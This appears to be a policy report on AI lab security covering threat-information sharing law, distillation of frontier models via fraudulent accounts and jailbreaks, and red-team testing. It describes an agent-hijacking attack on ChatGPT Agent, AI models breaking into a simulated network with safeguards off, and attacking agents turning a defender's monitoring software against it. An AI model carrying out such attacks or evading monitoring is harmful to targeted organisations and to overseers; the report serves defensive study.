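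### The official AI centre has not opened

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration promised a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) under the Department of Homeland Security. The center would give companies and agencies a formal channel for sharing threat intelligence and reporting flaws and incidents involving AI systems.

It was still in development in February 2026. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that there was no timeline, that a draft memo was circulating among the agencies, and that officials were considering "a couple of different options", according to Cybersecurity Dive. There was no public sign of a launch by early December 2026.

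A private group, separate from the government's centre, uses the name AI-ISAC. It announced its launch in an October 2025 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, which describes monitoring threats from the sea floor to outer space. Its remit is much wider than attacks on AI labs.

Andersen said he wanted to get the official centre right so that industry would not feel it needed to set up a parallel group later. Nextgov reported that he also didn't want to duplicate what private firms might already have. Technology companies have had their own centre, the IT-ISAC, for more than two decades. One reason to use it is that it already has members, analysts, confidentiality rules and links to other industries' centres. AI models also run on ordinary computers and networks, so its members would recognise many of the attacks on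 a lab. A new centre would have to earn companies' trust, and they might not know which centre to report to.

That argument is good for attacks on passwords, suppliers and network equipment, but weaker for attempts to steal model weights, which a lab may not want to describe to a large part of the technology industry. The IT-ISAC could create a smaller closed group for the labs and their cloud providers, which would be quicker to set up than a new organisation. Since at least April 2026, three of the labs have used the Forum to exchange information about one kind of attack, without waiting for the government to decide.

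### What the law protects, and for how long

Firms have two main legal worries about sharing. Customers, shareholders or regulators may use what a firm admits against it, and competitors who exchange information about customers can look like a cartel. If three labs share the names of suspicious resellers and all stop selling to them, the resellers might accuse the labs of a boycott.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows firms to monitor their networks and to share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other and the government. The legal term is broader than the technical one and covers methods of defeating a security control as well as traces such as internet addresses. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists limits on liability, exemption from public-records requests and protection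 for legally privileged material. The Act also provides an antitrust exemption and limits how regulators can use shared information to punish the firm that supplied it.

These protections have conditions. Before sharing anything, a firm has to remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. The antitrust exemption doesn't permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, and under the Act, an action isn't a cybersecurity threat if it only breaks a consumer service's terms. A lab can therefore share with some confidence how an intruder got past its login system, but it has to be more careful with the names and payment details of customers who have copied its model's answers.

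The antitrust risk may be smaller than firms fear. In 2014, before the Act passed, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years and has since renewed it in short stretches.

| Dates | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
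| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under the bill that reopened the government |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a retroactive renewal |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry date, which covered both gaps. That did not help a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a report. DiMolfetta's (2026) *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* reports the latest expiry date, 11 December.

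The House version of the annual defence bill contains a longer renewal, which would extend the Act through 2035. In the Senate, a procedural vote on that chamber's version failed by 50 to 46 in July, and floor debate had not begun as of early November. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November asking them to keep the House provision.

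The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out that companies could still legally share information after the Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, but without its protections for new exchanges. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, a collection of reactions by Alger (2026), Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said that some organisations had paused their sharing entirely until the protections returned. Cybersecurity Dive noted that businesses that had stopped might not want to start again for a two-month extension.

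It is hard to tell how much sharing the lapses prevented. Most of the people warning about them work for security companies or trade associations that want a long renewal, and none of them said how many firms had stopped sharing. But an expiry date a few weeks away clearly gives a lab's lawyers little reason to start negotiating with other firms over what to share and how, because those talks take time.

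The government also lost its usual setting for private talks with industry when the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. CIPAC had exempted joint meetings from a law that normally requires official advisory groups to meet in public, where few companies would discuss their weaknesses. More than a year passed before CISA formed a successor, ANCHOR-CI (Edwards, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, 2 July 2026). AI labs aren't an official critical infrastructure sector, so they would probably have to take part through the information technology sector.

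The White House has an AI task force that could settle some of these questions. On 12 November 2026 its members discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. They also discussed how operators of essential services could report attacks without fearing legal consequences. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who said the group could have trouble working with those operators because CISA isn't a member.

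### How the labs noticed that competitors were copying them

The best-documented case of AI labs sharing what they know concerns distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each disclosed that outsiders were distilling their models without permission.

Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The companies were most interested in Claude's reasoning, coding and ability to use software tools. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, they bought it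 from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests.

Anthropic could learn almost nothing from a single request. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is ordinary unless hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all focused on the same narrow skill. Anthropic also found accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. It then used technical details of the requests to link the accounts to companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers.

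Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch the whole process. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic wrote that, in some cases, industry partners confirmed its identification because they had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It said it was sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. According to Just Security, OpenAI had written to a House committee about DeepSeek employees who had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions.

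Pooling is especially useful against this kind of attack. A reseller spreads its requests over several labs and cloud platforms so that each sees only a part, but a pattern too faint for any of them to notice alone may be obvious when they combine what they have seen. The simple arithmetic above doesn't include this benefit, because it covers only methods that one firm catches by itself and then shares with the others.

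Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported on 6 April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three labs were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. In February the Forum had published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief on common copying methods. It warned that a copy might have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

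The labs have a stake in these accusations. The accused companies are their competitors, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected similar accusations and said that Beijing attached great importance to intellectual property. But three rival labs reported the same behaviour in the same month, and Anthropic gave numbers, names and methods that the accused companies could try to refute.

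Detecting the copying didn't stop it. In April, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies had had "mixed success" in their efforts against misuse of their models, and noted that they also have to keep their products easy to use (Toner, 2026). By July, the White House was accusing Moonshot of copying Fable, a newer Anthropic model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

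### Who taught whom

The government seems to have learned of the campaigns largely from the labs. On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. Anthropic had published much the same description two months earlier, also using the term "industrial-scale".

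The NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a fuller official account, advisory AA26-251A, on 8 September 2026. It added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account, with lists of the American models each company copied and the skills it sought. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

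Some of this clearly came from the labs. The advisory describes a company that switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the switch to Moonshot, but SecureWorld attributes it to MiniMax, as Anthropic did in February. Anthropic's disclosure also included the request that a model write out its reasoning step by step, which the agencies linked to DeepSeek.

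The most useful addition was a view across all the labs. No lab can tell from its own records that DeepSeek was drawing on Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models, or compare how DeepSeek treated each one. The agencies could compare the labs' reports, including information the companies might not share with each other. The April report on the Forum mentioned only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the advisory may also have been the first detailed account to reach some other model providers and resellers.

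The agencies also matched the copying to ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and described four methods that the catalogue lacked:

- pooling premium subscriptions among many users to get round regional and usage limits
- routing requests to many models through one central system
- automatically removing identifying details from requests
- choosing the cheapest route to each model

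Several of these happen largely on the attacker's side. A lab may notice that the requests it receives lack identifying details, but it can't easily tell that a Chinese company has built a system to remove them, or that the system compares prices before it picks a reseller. The agencies may have learned this from secret intelligence, a reseller, a former employee, or Chinese technical writing. If it came from intelligence, the advisory is a good example of sanitised knowledge reaching firms in a usable form.

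The agencies told labs to look for accounts that run day and night, log in from many places or use their full allowance from the first day. By February, Anthropic had already built tools to detect coordinated accounts, so this advice probably helped smaller companies more than the leading labs. A bolder suggestion was to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, for instance by making the model reason less deeply.

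Publishing that idea has drawbacks. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies already check the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures, and now they know which ones to expect. Legitimate customers who use a model heavily may also wonder whether the lab has quietly downgraded them. The agencies could have sent this part of their advice only to the labs, through a body such as the Forum, and published the rest.

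The advisory appeared six and a half months after Anthropic's disclosure, and the companies kept copying new models in the meantime. A lab that wants to stop an attack in progress should therefore expect more help from other labs than from a public advisory. Governments are more useful for a wider view of the attacks and for measures that no lab can take, such as sanctions or pressure on resellers abroad. *AI Distillation Attacks*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, likewise concludes that industry's defences are necessary but insufficient, and calls for targeted government action alongside them.

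The agencies also called for government, industry and allied nations to share more information, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. SecureWorld objected that competing labs had no established way to do this, and that the advisory named neither an organiser nor the legal protection companies would get. On the first point, SecureWorld overlooked the Forum, where three labs had been exchanging information for at least five months. The second objection is harder to answer, because the 2015 Act does not clearly cover distillation. The copiers' use of fake accounts, proxies and jailbreaks probably makes distillation more than a breach of terms of service, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a lab to withhold details that would identify a customer.

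### Whether the copiers are state actors

The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered the copying. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop, political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it.

A company isn't a state actor just because its government knows what it does, since it may still be working only for itself. Many governments know that their companies copy foreign products. On the public evidence, DeepSeek and the others are commercial competitors whose government has little reason to stop them. Evidence that Chinese officials had set them targets, paid for the accounts or received the results would change that assessment.

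The methods don't point to an intelligence service either. The companies needed money, engineers, resellers and many accounts, all of which a large business can get for itself. They also took less than a spy could steal. A thief with a lab's model weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imitation that the copier still has to train and may be worse than the original. The research group LawAI therefore argues that policymakers should distinguish distillation from the theft of a model and concentrate on illegitimate access.

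A lab has to block the same accounts whether a company or a ministry pays for them, so the distinction makes little difference to its defences. But it does affect what the case shows about sharing. The labs have shown that they can pool information about commercial copying, which is quite different from pooling information about a foreign intelligence service inside their networks.

Labs can report distillation with unusual comfort, because distillation implies that their models are worth copying and nobody has to resign over it. The culprits are foreign competitors of every American lab, and publicity may help the labs get policies they want. An intruder near the model weights is harder to report. The lab has to admit that its security failed, perhaps before it knows how badly, and it may lose customers to the firms it tells.

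### Free-riding, leaks and mistrust

When a firm shares a finding, its staff spend time writing the report and its lawyers check it, but most of the benefit goes to the other members, who did none of this work. Each firm therefore does best if the others report and it stays silent. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service has a similar problem, with one private platform supplying most of its indicators in 2024.

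The problem should be milder among labs because there are so few of them. Five firms can easily see which of them has contributed nothing for a year and stop sharing with it, which is harder in a group of 135. A lab is also more likely to need help from the same few firms again, so it has a good reason to be generous now.

Leaks become more likely as a group grows. If each firm carries a 2 per cent risk, as in the example of government secrets, expanding from five members to twenty roughly triples the chance of a leak. The same expansion raised the chance of catching a method from 23 to 64 per cent in the original example, but only from 20 to 44 per cent when firms had blind spots in common. Whether the larger group is worth it therefore depends on what it shares. A leaked file fingerprint does little harm, while a leak about a live investigation may prompt the intruder to hide or destroy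 evidence. Microsoft has had leaks from a programme that gives security companies early warning of software flaws.

A sensible group would share in two stages. The victim and its cloud provider could investigate with one or two trusted firms, then tell the rest of the group once they had shut the intruder out. Other labs might be under attack during the first stage, so the group should agree beforehand on how long it can last.

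Mistrust between competitors is harder to plan for. A report about stolen files may reveal what a lab was working on. Google trains its own models, belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and rents computers to other labs, so a lab that shares a report there may be describing its weaknesses to a company that is both its supplier and its rival. Removing the victim's name helps hide its identity in an industry with hundreds of firms, but when only five companies could have suffered an attack, a detail about chips or office locations may identify the victim.

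Participants in a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* nevertheless ranked information sharing second in importance, behind only a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. They scored possible measures for both importance and cost-effectiveness. The workshop refined the results of interviews with more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society.

Some of the study's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and security assessments to labs, and they disclosed that the study's recommendations on those subjects could bring the company business. They did not list information sharing as one of those subjects, so its ranking is less suspect than some of the others. RAND also had independent reviewers look for signs of bias. Still, the panel had only about 20 members, and replacing a few of them might move information sharing up or down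 several places.

The "dedicated, trusted systems" that participants ranked for sharing among labs, industry and government don't yet exist. The scores therefore reflect how valuable participants think sharing would be if firms trusted the system, not whether firms will come to trust it. Sharing ranked lower for cost-effectiveness, at sixth, perhaps partly because of the work needed to build that trust.

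Labs can start by sharing their detection methods, which help other labs most and are often easier to discuss than the incidents behind them. For example, a lab can explain how it spotted a false work history without saying whether the applicant got the job.

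## Red teaming that imitates a state attacker

Red teaming shows a firm how an attacker's methods would work on its own staff and systems. For example, a lab that has read how a competitor spotted a false work history can test whether its own recruiters would spot one by paying someone to apply for a job under a false name. Someone who knows a secret method can also help the firm by using it in a test, without explaining it.

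### Four kinds of test with similar names

Threat-led red teaming is an authorised attack on a firm's live systems that imitates a particular real adversary. The testers study who is likely to attack the firm and how, then try to reach whatever that adversary would want. Most of the firm's staff don't know about the test, so it shows whether they would notice an intruder and how they would respond.

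In an ordinary penetration test, testers look for weaknesses in a system the firm has chosen, such as its customer login page. They don't imitate a particular attacker, and the people who run the system usually know about the test. In purple teaming, attackers (the "red" team) try a method, defenders (the "blue" team) check whether their alarms went off, and the two teams fix any problems together. This improves alarms quickly, but it can't show whether the defenders would have noticed the attack without warning.

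AI labs also use "red teaming" to mean prompting a model to misbehave, for example by coaxing it into giving dangerous instructions. A lab can do a lot of this testing without learning whether a spy could copy the model's weights.

In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with OpenAI to test ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI's team found and at first thought useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The team then combined them with a way of hijacking the AI agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The government specialists found a serious weakness that OpenAI had missed, but it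 was in a product OpenAI sells rather than in the network where it keeps its model weights.

### Showing a weakness without explaining it

Suppose again that an American agency knows a foreign service has tampered with one make of cooling pump. The agency could send the lab a tester instead of a report. The tester opens some of the equipment and works out what an attacker in control of it could reach. The lab learns that nobody inspects pumps on delivery and that they share a network with more important machines. It can fix both problems without hearing about the intercepted message. The security chief can also show the evidence to colleagues, such as a purchasing manager who would ignore an unexplained warning but may pay more attention to a demonstration.

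But the finding may reveal the method. If a government tester opens only one make of pump, the engineers and any spy among them will guess why. The tester can make this less obvious by inspecting ten kinds of equipment and reporting every fault, which works well in a building with plenty of ordinary faults. Neither this nor sanitising works for a secret such as the name of a recruited employee.

Testers can sometimes imitate a state attacker without knowing the secret method it would use to break in. The lab gives them the access that method would have gained, such as an engineer's password or control of one server, and they continue the attack from there. The lab learns how much an intruder could do next and whether anyone would notice, but not how likely an intruder is to gain that access or how to prevent it.

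### How regulators test banks

British financial regulators have run threat-led tests since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the 2024 guide for participating firms, describes four phases that together usually take nine to twelve months.

The first phase takes about six weeks. A regulator normally asks for the test, though a firm can request one. The firm appoints a small control group of senior people, who are the only staff allowed to know about the test. They agree with the regulator on which services matter most, such as payments, and what an attacker might try to do to the systems behind them. The firm then hires two accredited outside companies, one to study the threat and one to carry out the attack.

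The intelligence company spends about ten weeks on its work. It describes how the firm looks to an attacker, including any leaked internal information, and profiles the attackers most likely to target the firm. It then writes scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive, a target and a set of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The scenarios are fictional, but they draw on real attacks and have to be probable, not just possible. The testing company turns them into a plan, which it presents to the regulator. Every step of the plan has to trace back to a scenario, a link the guide calls the "golden thread".

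In one possible scenario, a foreign service breaks into a software supplier and uses the supplier's access to reach a bank's payment system. To imitate this, the bank could give the testers a real supplier account with its usual permissions. The testers have about 14 weeks to see how far they can get. The bank's security staff respond as they would to a real intruder because they don't know it is a test. The testers stop before they do any damage, and the control group can halt the test at any time.

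In the last phase, which takes about four weeks, the firm completes its repair plan and the regulator starts to supervise the repairs. The rules require testers to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of cheating, such as by leaving its weakest systems out of the test, tipping off its security staff or pressing the testers for a kinder report.

The European Union has a similar scheme, which the European Central Bank's (ECB's) *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes as intelligence-led testing on live production systems. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law, makes such tests compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select. These firms must undergo one at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow, and the ECB is responsible for the tests at the most significant banks. The ECB updated TIBER-EU in early 2025 to match the law. A&O Shearman's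 *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* notes that the update made purple teaming mandatory. In this exercise, which follows the secret attack, the defenders learn from the people who attacked them, having first had to respond without warning.

### What the tests found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests. The testers most often imitated highly capable state actors, organised criminals and malicious insiders. They used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test.

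Most of the weaknesses were ordinary. Firms had left computers unpatched or badly configured, and staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly tuned alarms missed the early stages of attacks, and poorly divided networks helped intruders reach critical systems. Testers imitating states therefore made considerable progress with methods that a competent criminal could use. This fits Jeremie Harris's view that a state uses the least advanced capability that works.

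The figures don't show how hard the firms were to attack, because the Bank counted the tactics that worked and not those that failed. Testers with 14 weeks also look for easy weaknesses first, so they may never reach the harder ones at a firm with many easy ones.

The firms in these tests rated themselves above target in every area of threat intelligence. Their scores were highest for collecting, analysing and distributing intelligence, and lowest for planning and for defining what the firm needs to know. The Bank of England warned that this could leave firms with intelligence that doesn't match their needs. Knowing a lot about foreign hackers also doesn't ensure that a bank stores its passwords safely.

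### What would carry over to AI labs

An AI lab could use most of the CBEST process, though testers might target model weights, training methods or the systems that control power and cooling instead of payments. The guide requires every firm to consider scenarios involving malicious insiders and suppliers, which are also among a lab's main worries. A lab could hire a tester as an engineer, tell only two or three executives about the test, and see how much the tester could copy before anyone questioned it.

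The cloud provider would have to take part, since a lab can't authorise an attack on machines that belong to someone else. CBEST lets an outside supplier join the control group when a firm has outsourced an important system. A lab that rents its computers has outsourced most of its important systems, possibly to several providers. Each provider has other customers to protect, so it may forbid attacks on equipment that customers share, even though a state would have no reason to avoid that equipment.

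The threat report would be harder to write than one for a bank, because companies that study threats to banks have many past attacks to work from, while hardly any outsider has seen a state try to steal model weights. A government could fill this gap without revealing much. For example, it could review the draft scenarios and ask for one about a supplier of cooling equipment, without saying why. The commercial testers would run it with the others. Anyone who read the plan would see one supplier scenario among several, which would reveal less than a visit from an intelligence agency.

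A lab would also lack a regulator like the Bank of England, which can ask for a test, see the results and supervise the repairs. A lab that tests itself can choose an easy target. It can also leave a serious flaw unfixed for months, as OpenAI reportedly did. If such delays are common, labs need CBEST's last phase more than its first three.

### Who could play the state

*AI Security Priorities* argues that government teams could assess labs better than commercial ones by drawing on concrete intelligence from their agencies. It calls for agreed rules on what the teams may attack, how they handle sensitive findings and how labs fix the problems found. It also suggests that continuous testing may be more valuable than occasional visits, and points to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two inspectors full-time at each operating reactor.

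Resident testers could also slip a check based on secret intelligence into months of routine ones, where it would attract little attention. But they would see a lab's research and its worst weaknesses, which the lab may not want to show to a government that can delay its next model. Trump's June 2026 memorandum allows agencies to offer labs red teaming but doesn't require it.

It's also unclear whether the government has enough testers. CISA has its own red teams, but in March 2025 former contractors said the agency's cuts had affected its red-team work. CISA denied laying off its red team and said it had ended some contracts to avoid duplication. A lab would also have to compete with federal agencies, power companies and hospitals for the tests CISA can still run.

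Former government operators are easier to hire. The group that visited a data centre with the Harris brothers found a serious weakness just by walking around and asking questions. But former operators' secrecy agreements limit what they can demonstrate as well as what they can say, because using a classified method on a client would disclose it.

Commercial firms can imitate criminal gangs and, in some cases, the standard operations of a capable state (OC4), though often at a high price. *AI Security Priorities* says that no commercial service can fully simulate a top-priority state operation (OC5). Accreditation can help a lab choose a competent firm, and techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans to launch a scheme in late 2026 to vouch for companies that simulate adversaries. But a certificate can't show that testers know what a foreign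 intelligence service knows. British regulators encourage banks to change testing companies between tests, because each company has its own habits.

The most practical arrangement may be for a commercial team to do most of the testing and a few government specialists to choose some of the scenarios. If some of the commercial testers held security clearances, the specialists could tell them more.

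### A specification for the hardest tests

A lab can now claim to have passed a red-team test even if it hired only three people for two weeks and forbade them to trick its staff or enter its buildings. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a specification that would make such claims harder by setting how many experts a test needs, how long they work, what budget they have and what they may do, depending on which class of attacker the lab wants to resist.

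For the top class, the testers would start with advantages that normally only a state could get. The lab would give them an insider's login, the kind of access a zero-day exploit gives, entry to its buildings and full knowledge of its systems. Realistic intelligence about the adversary would guide these choices. The testers could use malicious software, deceive staff and run real or simulated human sources. Sometimes the lab's security team wouldn't know about the test.

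The specification would also cover repairs. The paper suggests two weeks for urgent flaws and four for high-priority ones, followed by a retest of each repair. Some findings would require a redesign instead of a patch. Testers would also report weaknesses they had noticed but couldn't exploit, since a better-resourced attacker might succeed. The paper recommends making testers' pay and reputation depend on finding problems, because otherwise a testing company that hopes to be hired again has a reason to find few.

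Very few people have the expertise to imitate a top-priority state operation, and they would need access to a lab's most sensitive systems, so a foreign intelligence service would be very interested in recruiting one of them. Labs may also reject rules for these tests that are too strict, while loose rules would let them underpay for a weak test and still claim to comply.

The paper's panel ranked the specification second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The ranking deserves some suspicion because, as the authors disclosed, the specification could bring business to Irregular, the red-teaming company where three of them work. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the rankings.

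The proposal may still be right despite the conflict of interest, and parts of the paper go against Irregular's interest. The paper says government teams could do better than commercial ones and that no company can fully imitate the strongest attackers. Labs should still be wary of a test specification written mainly by the companies that would sell the tests. Government testers, labs and cloud providers could write it together, and someone with no stake in the business could check whether labs that pass have fewer breaches.

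### AI as the attacker

Expert testers are scarce and expensive, so labs may want AI models to do some of the work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

AISI had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

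| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Progress has been fast. In April the best model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed a much easier AISI test in only three of ten attempts.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main conditions that favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no person or AI to respond to an alarm. One important Windows defence was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6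 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as calling this "assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but weaker evidence that they can break into one.

Other conditions held the models back, including a lack of internet access and human guidance. AISI thinks better supporting software or a larger budget could improve their results. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

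An earlier experiment did include a defender. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to imitate five Russian, Chinese and North Korean hacking groups, using MITRE's public descriptions of them. The attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. A defending AI had half an hour to prepare, and the two sides then fought for about five and a half hours. The attackers compromised a simulated company network in all ten runs but failed in all ten against a simulated military network.

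The military result is less encouraging than it looks. In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that an AI attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military-grade network with no defender. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time wouldn't have changed the result, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating old ones. That may be true of Opus 4.6, but the Astra models worked for much longer on Zero Energy and succeeded.

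The imitation was also only partly convincing. In the ten successful runs, between 55 and 80 per cent of the techniques the agents used appeared in the public profile of the group they were imitating. Some of that overlap would probably have occurred anyway, because many groups use the same common techniques. In eight of those runs, the agents used the defender's own monitoring software against it, though none of the profiles included this tactic. Agents working from public profiles can't reproduce a group's secret methods, but they may invent methods of their own.

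### Whether labs can now invent the methods themselves

In Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its earlier networks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself. It was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a goal.

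For software, labs can now generate some of the knowledge that used to belong mostly to governments. A lab can run its strongest model against its own network before anyone outside has the model, with safeguards off and full access to the lab's code. A hundred runs like AISI's would cost $16,800 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. That is very little for a lab, although it would also need people to supervise the runs and fix the problems found.

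The models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in tests on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra solved none of the "Elite" ones. Irregular sells such assessments, but it has no obvious reason to understate what a customer's model can do. The hardest attacks may still require a state's best people, or a model that no lab has yet released.

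A lab can find many flaws in its software and still miss the ones a state is using. Suppose a foreign service holds three zero-days in that software, and the lab's model has a 60 per cent chance of finding each one. The lab has only about a one in five chance of finding all three, and the service needs only one. The search is still worth doing because every repair removes a flaw that attackers could use, and the lab doesn't have to know who would have used it.

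The lab's head start may also be short. According to Help Net Security, Haigh said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag the strongest models by four to six months. He expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. A state could then run one on its own computers, where no AI lab would see what the state was doing.

Testing by AI leaves out much of what makes a state different from a criminal gang. A model can write a convincing job application, but it can't work in an office for two years while reporting to a foreign intelligence officer, swap a component in a warehouse, or get past a guard. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive or recruit, and no building to enter. But cheap AI hackers could take over much of the routine network testing, letting a lab spend more of its budget on people who test its hiring, deliveries and buildings.

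### Why a pass doesn't show that a state would fail

A state can spend far more effort on an attack than any tester can. Five testers working for the 14 weeks that CBEST suggests put in about 1.3 person-years. Even a standard state operation, as RAND defines it, uses 100 people for a year. Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't blackmail an engineer or threaten the engineer's relatives abroad. Under the Bank of England's guide, physical attacks may also be outside the scope of a test.

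A lab can also pass its tests by luck. Suppose the testers are as good as a state team, and each would succeed in one attempt out of five. The lab has a 51 per cent chance of passing three tests in a row, but a state that makes ten independent attempts has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts on a valuable lab is plausible, given how many operations RAND thinks a leading cyber power can mount in a year.

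Even a perfect record covers only the methods the testers tried, on the systems the lab had at the time. Labs change quickly, and a new computing cluster or supplier can open a way in that didn't exist during the last test.

Failing a test is much more useful to a lab than passing one, because it identifies a weakness that the lab can repair. A lab that passes should therefore give the testers more help in the next test, perhaps an engineer's login or a place on the data centre's maintenance crew, and keep adding help until they succeed. It will then know how much help an attacker needs, and it can ask the government whether any foreign intelligence service could get that much.

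## Disclosure of vulnerabilities and breaches

When a test or a real attack exposes a weakness at an AI lab, the lab has to decide whom to tell. It can tell the maker of the faulty software, so that they can fix it. It can tell a regulator that someone broke in, or tell the public how the attack worked. People call all of these "disclosure", but other firms and attackers learn different things from each.

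### What other firms and attackers learn

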